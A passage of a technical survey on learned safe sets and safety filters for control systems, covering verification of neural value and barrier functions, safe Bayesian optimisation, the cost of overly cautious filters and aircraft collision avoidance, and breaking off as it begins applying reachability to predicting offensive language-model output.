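Solanki and colleagues establish ε₁ and ε₂ with an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula. They use it to search for a state and time at which the error exceeds the limit. If the solver proves that none exists, the limit holds everywhere. If it finds one, they train the network further with extra samples near that point and check again. The solver allows a small numerical tolerance, so it may report a violation that isn't real, but it never misses a real one.

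This search covers the narrow bands that random samples miss. If a smooth network learned the false solution for the boat drifting towards a quay, its equation error would be about 1 on the line where that solution breaks down, so the solver could not certify a smaller limit on the error.

The team tested the method on a system with two state variables, a mass that a controller pushes along a line. The task was to find the states the mass could reach within one second. The network had 16 neurons, compared with three layers of 512 in Lin and Bansal's DeepReach networks.

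| Total error limit | Training before the check | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 0.27 | None | 22 s | Violation found |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 0.243 | None | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 0.2187 | None | 237 s | Violation found |

More training could not bring the error below 0.2187, so the best certified limit was 0.243, after about three hours of computing. That is large for this problem, since the value at the centre of the starting set is only −0.5. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the network's size in practice.

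### Verifying a barrier function

An engineer can prove that a learned set is safe without knowing how close the network is to the true value function. It is enough to prove that the network is a control barrier function, which makes its nonnegative region a safe set. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) do this by dividing the state space into boxes. For each box, they bound the network's output, its slopes and the system's motion, then combine these bounds into a worst case for the barrier inequality.

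The algorithm splits any box where the worst case breaks the inequality, down to a minimum size. If boxes of that size still fail, it adds their centres to the training data and continues training. The bounds are cautious because they combine the worst values of the output, slopes and motion, even if no single state has all three. Passing the check therefore proves that the barrier is valid, but a valid barrier can still fail it.

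On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the box method took 1,214 seconds to train and verify a network of 36 neurons. A version that used an SMT solver instead had not produced a verified barrier after 5,312 seconds. The solver took 1.34 seconds to find each violation, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method. Another method, which trained without verification, finished in 585 seconds, and its learned barrier violated the inequality at about 13 of a million grid points, few enough that a random test could easily miss them.

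The verified set was somewhat smaller than the one computed on a grid, partly because training requires the inequality to hold with a margin. Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier with two layers of 256 neurons for a robot with four state variables moving among obstacles, but they report computing times only for the pendulum. As with other box methods, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Their proof assumes that the controller acts continuously, and they leave the gap between this assumption and a real digital controller as an open question.

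*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024) speeds up the search for violations and the verification of the network, and adds a training term that enlarges the safe set. The method produced verified value functions for all nine control tasks in a new benchmark.

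## Enlarging a safe set with new data

A verified set may be small only because the engineer knew little about the system when computing it. New measurements can enlarge it, but they have to come from the system itself, and entering an unverified state could cause a failure. Every experiment therefore has to stay inside the current set while providing information about the states outside it.

### SafeOpt

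*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for problems without dynamics, such as choosing the settings of a medical device. Each setting x has an unknown result f(x) and is safe if f(x) is at least zero. The engineer supplies a seed, one or more settings known to be safe. SafeOpt is for tasks where no failure is acceptable. A robot for which a few crashes are acceptable may learn faster without it.

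After each measurement, a statistical model gives a lower bound low(x) and an upper bound high(x) on the result at every setting. SafeOpt also assumes that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Its new safe set is

Sₜ = all settings x′ with low(x) − L × |x − x′| ≥ 0 for some x in Sₜ₋₁

A good result at one setting thus certifies nearby settings as safe, as with the Lipschitz balls described earlier. SafeOpt then measures next inside the enlarged set and repeats the update.

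SafeOpt considers safe settings that could still be the best and those, called expanders, that would enlarge the set if their results reached high(x). Of these, it measures the one with the widest gap between its bounds. In simulations, a simpler rule that always picked the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor settings near the edge of the set.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the highest speed from which the car can stop within 40 metres, but doesn't know how strong its brakes are. The setting x is the speed at the start of braking, and f(x) is the distance left in front of the wall, which is really 40 − x²/10. The engineer knows that 5 m/s is safe, that f changes by at most 5 metres for each m/s, and that measurements are accurate to within 1 metre. If the measurements happen to be exact, the first four trials give these results, with certified speeds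 rounded down:

| Speed tested (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Lower bound (m) | Highest speed certified (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 12.3 |
| 12.3 | 24.9 | 23.9 | 17.0 |
| 17.0 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 19.0 |
| 19.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 19.5 |

The car never hits the wall. The steps shrink, and the certified speed approaches 19.7 m/s, below the true limit of 20 m/s. At 19.7 m/s, the remaining distance equals the measurement error.

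Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the engineer chooses, SafeOpt tests only safe settings. It also finds, after a finite number of tests, a setting almost as good as the best one it could safely reach. They tried it on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where the settings were patterns of electrical stimulation. A standard optimiser that ignored safety soon chose unsafe patterns, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set.

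*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a successor that first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it.

### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

SafeOpt gets its bounds from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the results at two settings are related. For most kernels, this relation weakens with distance. Given some measurements, the process provides an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. After a single measurement y at x₁, with noise variance s² and a kernel scaled so that k(x, x) = 1, these are

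μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y / (1 + s²)

σ(x)² = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + s²)

The kernel is close to 1 near x₁, so the estimate there is close to y and the uncertainty is small. It falls toward 0 with distance from x₁, so the measurement has almost no effect on points far away.

The bounds are μ(x) ± βσ(x). With β = 2, they would contain the result at any one setting about 95% of the time if f were a random draw from the process. But SafeOpt requires them to hold at every setting at once and after every measurement. If the results at 20 settings were unrelated, all 20 would lie within the bounds only 39% of the time.

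Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that does provide the guarantee. For normally distributed noise of known variance, it is

β = B + √(2 ln(D/δ))

B is an upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how large and how wiggly f is relative to the kernel. D is the determinant of I + K/s², where K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured settings, and it grows as measurements are added. With B = 10, s = 0.1 and δ = 1%, β is already 14.3 after one measurement. Bounds that wide can prevent the set from growing at all. Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as fixing β at 2, 3 or 4.

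### Why an unsafe gap stops the search

SafeOpt converges to the settings it can reach from the seed through a chain of known-safe ones, which may be only part of the full safe set. For example, mixtures of hydrogen and air can burn when they contain between about 4% and 75% hydrogen, so mixtures below 4% and above 75% are both safe from ignition. If f is the distance in percentage points to the nearest edge of the flammable range, counted as negative inside the range, then L is 1.

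An engineer who starts at 1% measures a margin of 3 and certifies everything up to 4%. The engineer cannot certify anything beyond 4% by testing other mixtures in the lower region, because each mixture's margin is exactly its distance from 4%. SafeOpt will therefore never test the mixtures above 75%, even though they are safe.

The same happens with any unsafe gap. If L is correct, the interval certified around a setting contains only safe settings, so it can't extend across an unsafe one. In higher dimensions the certified region is a ball, and a ball that reached a second safe region would also contain the unsafe points on the straight line from its center to that region.

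The data from the lower region would look the same if every mixture above 4% were flammable, so they don't justify testing 80%. Sui and colleagues note that no algorithm can certify a setting outside the reachable set from this information. The engineer has to supply a second seed, perhaps from a chemistry handbook, or make a stronger assumption about f. For instance, a kernel for functions that repeat at regular intervals could certify settings across a gap, but the guarantee would hold only if f did repeat.

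Noise can also keep the search from reaching some safe settings, even when the safe region is connected. If the two halves of the region are joined only by settings whose margin is smaller than the measurement error, the search stops at those settings.

### Learning the dynamics from inside the set

When a system has dynamics, each experiment also moves it to a new state, from which it must still be able to recover. Suppose the engineer knows only that the next state in the doubling system is ax + u, with a between 1.5 and 2.5. At the edge of a set from −c to c, the strongest push back towards zero keeps the system inside only if ac − 1 ≤ c, or c ≤ 1/(a − 1). In the worst case, a = 2.5, the largest such set runs from about −0.67 to 0.67.

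The engineer now starts the system at 0.5 and measures the next state to within 0.05, which determines a to within 0.1. If the estimate is 2, then a is at most 2.1 and the set grows to ±0.91. The larger set allows a second measurement from 0.9, which reduces the error in a to 0.056. The set then grows to ±0.95, still within the true limit of ±1.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a Gaussian process to learn errors in the model that can differ from state to state. Their method grows a region of attraction, an invariant set from which a policy brings the system back to a resting point. It uses a Lyapunov function W, which must fall at every step, and repeats three steps:

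1. For each state and action, compute an upper bound on W at the next state.
2. Choose the policy that gives the largest level set of W in which this bound is always below the present value of W.
3. Among the actions that certainly lead back into the level set, try the one with the most uncertain outcome, and add the result to the data.

The trial action may differ from the policy's choice. This is safe because the next state is still in the level set, so the policy can take over from there. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) presented an earlier algorithm that also learned from experiments inside the region.

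Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every level set found this way is an inner approximation of the region from which the current policy recovers. With enough data, the method does at least as well as an idealised learner that starts from the same seed and knows the outcomes inside its safe set to within a small error. That learner uses the same W and class of policies, so a poor choice of either can permanently exclude safe states.

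The theorem covers an idealised algorithm. The team tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, which keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of full exploration. They gave the algorithm a model of the pendulum with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the verified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. To speed up learning, however, they fixed β at 2, which makes the bounds likely to hold at any one state but not at all states at once.

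### Adjusting the disturbance bounds

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats the model's errors as a disturbance, such as wind, that depends on the state. The framework computes the safe set for the worst disturbance within some bounds. Wide bounds make the set small, but if the bounds are too narrow, the set may be unsafe. A Gaussian process estimates the disturbance from the difference between predicted and observed motion, and the framework recomputes the bounds and the set as data arrive.

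For the car, the disturbance could be the slope of the road. If a downhill slope might reduce the braking deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s², the set is v² ≤ 8d. Suppose measurements taken while driving show that the slope reduces the deceleration by at most 0.2 m/s². The set then grows to v² ≤ 9.6d, which is 98% of the maximal safe set if the road is in fact level. If the measurements show a steeper slope than expected, the bounds widen and the set shrinks.

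The old bounds may be wrong while the set is being recomputed, but Fisac and colleagues prove that part of the old set can remain safe. Suppose the last 5 metres before the wall slope more steeply than the bounds allow. The model's value function is V = d − v²/9.6, so every state with V = 5 is at least 5 metres from the wall, where the bounds are correct. A car that starts braking in one of these states stops before the steep part. In general, if the bounds hold at every state where V equals some number α ≥ 0, the backup policy can keep the system in the set of states with V ≥ α.

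The appropriate α is unknown, so the filter keeps updating the probability that the bounds hold at the current state, and switches to the backup policy when this probability falls too low. Checking a whole contour of V would give a stronger guarantee, but standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 points at a time. Checking only the current state is quicker, but it guarantees only that the backup policy is likely to keep V from falling at that moment.

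The team tested the framework on a real quadrotor flying between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres apart. The quadrotor began learning in mid-air with an untrained controller and never crashed. In another flight, it started with cautious bounds and gradually enlarged its safe set. The team then switched on a fan that the quadrotor had never encountered. The quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air with the online check on, but the fan could drive it into the ground with the check off.

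These experiments used two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), Herbert, Choi and colleagues extended the approach to a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. They split the model into three smaller systems, started each update from the previous solution and used a coarse grid before a fine one. The last two changes cut the update time from about three hours to two minutes.

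### How many trajectories are enough

Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023), in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, work out how many experiments a learner needs and when it cannot succeed. In their main setting there is no control. The learner repeatedly chooses a starting state and then observes the system for T steps. It is given the region the system must stay in and a set of candidate dynamics that includes the true one. A starting state is acceptable only if every candidate that fits the data so far would keep the system in the region for all T steps.

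For a linear system with n state variables, the next state is Ax, where x is the current state and A is an unknown matrix. A one-step trajectory shows what A does to one direction, and n independent directions determine A, so at most n trajectories are needed whenever one-step learning is possible. A two-step trajectory usually covers two directions, so n/2 trajectories (rounded up) are typically enough. One trajectory of unlimited length is typically enough if the state settles towards zero under every candidate system. These counts assume measurements without noise.

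In one example, two state variables must both stay between 1 and 3. Each variable's next value is a weighted sum of the two current values, with a weight between 1 and 2 on the variable itself and between 0 and 1 on the other. The next value of the first variable could be as high as 2x₁ + x₂, which is at most 3 only if both variables are 1, so the learner has to start at (1, 1).

Suppose the system moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The first variable's weights must then be 1 and 0. The second variable's weights add up to 2, so its next value is at most the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂. This makes (2, 1) an acceptable start, and a trajectory from there determines the remaining weights. A learner that had to choose all its experiments in advance could only have started each one from (1, 1).

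Sometimes safe learning is impossible. For example, if nothing is known about the effect of the second variable, any start where it isn't zero might throw the system out of the region. Every acceptable experiment must then set that variable to zero, so its effect can't be learned. The algorithm of Ahmadi and colleagues detects such cases and stops when every acceptable start is a combination of those already tried and more than one matrix still fits the data. They prove that no other sequence of safe experiments could have succeeded, and that longer trajectories would not have helped.

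### When the assumptions are wrong

All these guarantees depend on a limit that the data cannot confirm, such as L, the norm B or the collection of candidate dynamics. Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens to SafeOpt when its confidence bounds are wrong. They ran it 10,000 times on one randomly generated function, with a correct value of L and three choices of β:

| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe test |
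|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula, with the norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula, with the true norm | 0 |

The formula was set to allow at most 1% of runs (100 runs) to fail, but 13% failed when the norm was understated.

In practice, nobody knows the true norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that engineers currently cannot derive an upper bound on it from what they typically know about a system. Simply choosing a very high bound can stop the safe set from growing. *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability.

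Fiedler and colleagues avoid the norm altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies a setting x′ if a measurement y at some safe setting x satisfies

y − E − L × |x − x′| ≥ 0

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The braking example above follows this rule, with E equal to 1 metre. The Gaussian process only chooses the next test, so a poor kernel can waste tests but can't make them unsafe. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never makes an unsafe test, though it has no guarantee of exploring the whole reachable set.

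L has a physical meaning, so it is easier to relate to engineering knowledge than the norm is. But *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* points out that L is similarly hard to estimate. Measuring L from scratch would also require experiments, which would have to be safe before anyone knew L.

Methods for unknown dynamics have the same weakness. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, prove that their computed set lies inside the maximal safe set if the model's errors stay within the assumed bounds. They base those bounds on how much several neural networks disagree, and they call this approach a heuristic. If the networks had all learned the same wrong speed, as in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, they would agree with each other and the bounds would be too narrow.

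Reusing data can weaken a guarantee even when the model is right. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to compute sets in which a system with random dynamics can probably be kept for a given number of steps. The main theorem applies to a set chosen in advance and requires independent data for each step of the calculation. In practice, a robot would use the same growing record to find a set and repeatedly enlarge it. Hashimoto and colleagues say their theory motivates that procedure but does not cover it unless the engineer certifies the final set separately.

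## What caution costs, and when it is unnecessary

Until new data arrive, a system must use its current safe set, which may be much smaller than the maximal one. Suppose a driver is 100 metres from the wall, travelling at the car's top speed of 20 m/s, and wants to stop at the wall as soon as possible. With the maximal safe set, the filter starts braking 40 metres from the wall and the trip takes 7 seconds. The trip takes 7.5 seconds with v² ≤ 8d, and 9 seconds with v² ≤ 5d, which covers 71% of the maximal safe set. With v² ≤ 2d, the car starts outside the set, so the filter's guarantee doesn't apply.

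How much caution restricts a system also depends on which safe states the learned set leaves out. Even a thin buffer in front of a wall, for example, rules out parking against it.

### What overrides do to the task

A filter need not reduce performance if its safe set is large enough. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves this for a filter that overrides an action only if the action would take the system out of the maximal safe set. The best safe controller never takes such an action, so the filter never changes its behavior. Every other controller becomes safe once filtered, so no filtered controller can do better than the best safe one. A controller trained with the filter in place can therefore match the best safe controller in the long run. With a smaller set, the same argument shows only that it can match the best controller that stays inside that set.

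The paper's experiments suggest that a controller may not need access to every safe state. In two simulated driving tasks, one filter kept the robot in states from which a learned backup policy could stop it, a set that may have been smaller than the maximal safe set. The robot broke no safety rule during training, and its final scores matched or exceeded those of a controller trained without a filter.

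A controller trained without the filter can do much worse, because overrides take it to states that were not in its training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm with two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in the direct path. It hit the obstacle in every run without a filter and in none with the filter. The table shows how often the arm completed the task, with or without a collision, in 20 runs per setting.

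| Task and model | No filter | Filter | Filter and varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge, π0.5 | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% | 75% |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% | 75% |
| Drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% | 70% |

For the last column, the team used the same number of demonstrations but included curved and sideways paths to the goal. The models could then continue after the filter had pushed the arm off its usual path. The filter was still necessary. Without it, the π0.5 model collided in 20% of runs on the sponge task, and in 50% when the obstacles differed from those in training.

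The overrides in this experiment were necessary because the direct path was blocked. A safe set that is too small adds unnecessary overrides, and each of these can also push the robot into unfamiliar states.

How much an override reduces task completion also depends on what the backup policy does. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), a robot that retreated from the hazard completed many more tasks than one that held still. Two other strategies changed the robot's action as little as possible. They left the robot close to the hazard, which increased the remaining danger without measurably improving task success.

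Some filters limit unnecessary overrides directly. The one in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) samples many possible action sequences and lets the nominal action through if it finds a safe way to continue. It is designed to override only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist.

People may switch off a safeguard that interrupts them too often. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large airliners, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, reports that TCAS alerts too often during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, so pilots often switch off its instructions there.

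### Starting outside the set

A safe set guarantees nothing about a system that starts outside it. Suppose an engineer certified the set v² ≤ 5d using a backup policy that brakes at only 2.5 m/s². A car 40 metres from the wall and travelling at 18 m/s is outside this set, although it could still stop before the wall by braking fully. If the filter applies the backup policy, the car hits the wall at 11 m/s. If the car brakes fully instead, it enters the certified set after 1.9 seconds, about 15 metres from the wall.

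Filters that search for a plan have the same problem. If a search fails, they can fall back on the last valid plan, but a system that starts outside the set has no earlier plan. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) points out that a system can start outside the set in practice, and that an unmodelled disturbance can push a running system out of it. A smaller set makes both more likely.

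Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add a recovery procedure. If no plan satisfies all the limits, the filter finds the plan that violates them least. It then considers only actions that require no larger violations and chooses the one closest to the nominal controller's output. The filter can always choose an action this way, but the procedure alone doesn't ensure that the system returns to the set. They therefore tighten the limits for later steps of the plan and use a barrier function to evaluate its final state. With these changes, the total planned violation falls at every step and the system converges back to the set. They demonstrated the method in simulations of a vehicle and a system with two state variables.

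*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) also guarantees a return to the safe set, provided that the set meets a stricter invariance condition. Neither method helps once failure is unavoidable. They are most useful if the set left out safe states, or if the system can briefly break a limit without serious harm, as when a car drifts over a lane marking.

A filter with an extremely small safe set is nearly always in this position. The version of ConDR that classified every state as unsafe led to about twice as many collisions as using no filter.

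### Refusals that the representation forces

More training can't always make a filter less cautious. If its input lacks the information that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, it has to treat both alike.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how much caution this forces on a filter that works from latent states. They take a log of actions, each labelled safe or unsafe by its outcome, and group similar actions taken in similar latent states into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

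For example, suppose the filter for the car knows the distance to the wall but not the speed. A log of 1,000 safe and 70 unsafe actions might look like this:

| Distance to the wall | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 metres | 200 | 60 |
| 20–40 metres | 300 | 10 |
| 40–60 metres | 500 | 0 |

The first two cells are mixed and contain 500 of the 1,000 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject both mixed cells to reject all 70 unsafe actions, which also rejects half the safe actions.

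The general proof is the same count. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ unsafe ones. A filter that accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, along with all aⱼ safe actions in it. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

A filter that refuses only the mixed cells reaches this minimum exactly.

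The engineer can reduce the overlap by accepting some unsafe actions or by improving the representation. In the example, accepting the middle cell would allow 300 more safe actions but also 10 unsafe ones. Alternatively, suppose 240 of those 300 safe actions were taken below 10 m/s, where the car needs less than 10 metres to stop. A sensor that showed whether the speed was above or below 10 m/s would separate those 240 from the unsafe actions and cut the overlap to at most 26%.

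Mootz and colleagues compared three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block was visible only in the camera images. If the filter rejected an action, the ball braked. The first design trained a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second also used the safety labels to train the world model itself. The third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate network on the images, the ball's position and speed, and the safety labels.

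The team calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The last two columns of the table cover the 109 runs in which the ball could reach the goal.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 61% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate safety network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 22% |

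The planner also reached 72% of goals without a filter, but the ball touched a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. The separate network reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. With the other two designs, the ball touched a wall in 1% of runs or fewer, but they also stopped most runs before the goal.

To find out why the first two designs refused so often, the team created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. The same action was safe in one scene of each pair and unsafe in the other. The ordinary world model's filter never distinguished the two scenes, because the latent state no longer represented the block. The separate network's filter classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs.

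The filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap because each used a classifier that could distinguish actions within a cell. The overlap therefore isn't a lower bound on how many safe actions these filters refuse. It also depends on the size of the cells. With twice as many latent cells, it fell to about 85% for the ordinary world model and 37% for the separate network. If every action had its own cell, it would be zero for any representation.

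The representation isn't the only cause of refusals. A classifier given the exact positions of the ball and block still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the separate network's 16%. At the same 2% setting, the first design accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block, so a filter can be very cautious and still miss a particular danger. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model.

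### Unsafe actions that the filter never chooses

A filter may not need to tell safe actions from unsafe ones everywhere, even when it can. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) considers a filter that picks the permitted action closest to the nominal controller's request. Wrongly permitting an unsafe action matters only if this filter might pick it.

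In the doubling system at x = 0.5, the next state is 1 + u, so the safe actions run from −1 to 0. Suppose the controller requests u = 0.3. The closest safe action is 0, at a distance of 0.3. The actions between 0 and 0.6 are unsafe but closer to the request, so the filter would pick one of them if it permitted any. Actions above 0.6 are also unsafe, but they are farther from the request than 0 is, so the filter will never pick them as long as it permits 0.

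An unsafe action in a safe state belongs to the critical set if it is at least as close to the controller's request as the closest safe action is. In this state, the set contains the actions above 0 and up to 0.6. If the controller requests a safe action, the critical set is empty in that state, and the filter can permit every unsafe action there without causing harm.

Massiani and colleagues consider learned constraints that permit the closest safe action in every safe state and include their own boundary, so that a closest permitted action always exists. They prove that a filter using such a constraint makes the same choices as one using the exact set of safe actions if and only if the constraint excludes the whole critical set.

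To prove the "if" part, suppose the constraint excludes the critical set. The constraint permits the closest safe action, so the filter's choice is at least as close to the request as that action. An unsafe choice that close would belong to the critical set, which the constraint excludes, so the choice is safe and no safe action is closer. For the "only if" part, suppose the constraint permits a critical action. That action is at least as close to the request as the closest safe one, so the filter could pick it or something even closer, and its choices would no longer match.

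By this theorem, overestimating the brakes in the earlier example is harmless if the driver always keeps v² below 8d without the filter's help, but not if the driver relies on the filter to brake.

### An experiment with four failures

Massiani and colleagues tested the idea on a toy system with one state variable and one action. The nominal controller was a fixed linear rule. The learner began with a small set of permitted state-action pairs and used a Gaussian process to update it after every step. It did no separate exploration and always took the permitted action closest to the controller's output, so its data came from the part of the system the controller used.

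After 20 runs and 196 samples, the system had failed four times. The learned constraint excluded 43% of the viable set, which contains all safe state-action pairs. Yet the filter's actions differed from the best safe ones by 2% of the action range on average and 10% at most. The resulting policy was safe from nearly every state in the maximal safe set.

This is good evidence that a learner can ignore much of the viable set if the controller doesn't use it. It is weaker evidence that overestimates can be harmless, because the reported error is the 43% that the constraint left out. The case for tolerating overestimates depends mainly on the theorem.

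The theorem holds for one controller at a time. Suppose the filter in the doubling example permits the actions from −1 to 0 and, by mistake, those from 0.7 to 1. When the controller requests 0.3, the filter picks 0 and the system stays safe. If an engineer installs a new controller that requests 0.8, the filter allows it, and the next state is 1.8, from which failure is unavoidable. The new controller has made the mistake critical, although the filter and the system are unchanged.

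A controller that is still learning causes this problem repeatedly, and Massiani and colleagues note that the critical set changes with the controller. If the controller picks actions at random, every unsafe action available in a safe state is critical. When they tested such a controller, the learned constraint had to cover nearly all of the viable set, and after 197 samples it left out only 9% of it.

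A filter based on the maximal safe set works with any controller, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. A correct inner approximation also remains safe when the controller changes, though it may reduce performance more.

The learner discovers critical actions by trying them, so failures during learning must also be acceptable. Four failures in 20 runs would be unacceptable for an aircraft or a robot working near people. Even if a robot can fall over safely, results from a system with one state variable show little about how many falls a learner would need with ten.

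### Weighing failures against lost performance

Whether caution is worthwhile depends on the costs on both sides. For a single action, a simple rule is to permit it if

q(1 − r)C < G + eC

The left side is the expected loss from permitting the action. It is the product of q, the probability that the controller can no longer avoid failure; 1 − r, the probability that nothing else prevents the harm; and C, the loss from a failure. Here r is the probability that something outside the controller prevents the harm, such as a person catching a falling robot. The right side is the expected loss from overriding the action. It is the lost performance G plus eC, where e is the probability that the override itself causes a failure.

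Suppose a robot's next movement has a 1% chance of making it drop a box, and the delay would cost $1 if the safety filter overrode the movement. If the contents are worth $20, the expected loss is 20 cents, so the robot should go ahead. If the box contains a $5,000 vase, the expected loss is $50, so the filter should override. If a padded floor would save the vase 99 times out of 100, the expected loss falls to 50 cents, and the robot can go ahead.

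An engineer can also use the rule to work out how much evidence is needed. If a failure is ten million times as bad as an override and nothing else can prevent it, q has to be below one in ten million. Showing this by testing, with 99.9% confidence, would take about 69 million tests without a failure. An inner approximation with a proof is then far more practical. If no trade-off could make a failure acceptable, the rule doesn't apply, and the engineer needs a guarantee.

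The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS uses hand-written rules. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that more than 80% of TCAS alerts recorded in busy US airspace occurred during normal operations. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar, who works on air traffic control there, still describes TCAS as safe but prone to false alarms.

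*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. Its designers assign a large penalty to near collisions, small penalties to alerts, and extra penalties to reversing an instruction. A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision and finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be best to delay the alert until it is clear which will be higher, because an early alert might be unnecessary or might send the pilot the wrong way.

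Holland and colleagues compared the systems on millions of simulated encounters, based on nine months of US radar data. TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to 3.6% of the risk without any system, and ACAS X reduced it to 1.5%. ACAS X also halved the near collisions caused by the system's own instructions, which correspond to e in the rule. In replays of real encounters, it gave at least 50% fewer alerts. These improvements took nine rounds of adjusting the costs, and the first three versions gave more disruptive instructions to climb or descend than TCAS.

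Most engineers don't have that much data for estimating q, but they can instead add a penalty for failure to a controller's training. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for deterministic systems, a large enough finite penalty makes the best controller avoid failure wherever it can. Raising the penalty further doesn't harm that ideal controller's task performance. In practice, a very large penalty can make training unstable or discourage exploration, and the proof doesn't cover the errors of a trained network.

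The right amount of caution can also change while a system is running. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) scores how trustworthy the nominal controller is at each moment and uses a more cautious filter when the score is low. This is meant to avoid unnecessary overrides in the conditions the controller was designed for and reserve the most cautious filter for other conditions. The method requires a reliable score. If the score stayed high in an unfamiliar situation, the system would use the least cautious filter when the controller was most likely to be wrong.

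## Learned safe sets for language models and AI agents

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state and the next token is the action. An agent also acts through software tools, so its actions include tool calls such as deleting a file or buying an item. The failure set contains harmful text or, for an agent, harmful outcomes such as a crash or an overspent budget.

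For a chatbot, the maximal safe set is very large, because the model can stop or change the subject at any point before it has written something harmful. Predicting what it will write if nobody intervenes is the hard part. An agent may not be able to avoid harm by stopping. If it is steering a car, for example, the car keeps moving when the agent stops producing output.

### Predicting offensive text

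Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, introduced BRT-Align, which learns which states lead to offensive text. A language model's full state grows with every token, so BRT-Align uses a summary, the hidden state that the model's 20th layer computes for the latest token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates the probability that the text so far is offensive, and the margin ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability. The value is the lowest margin in the rest of the response, assuming that the model always picks its most likely next token:

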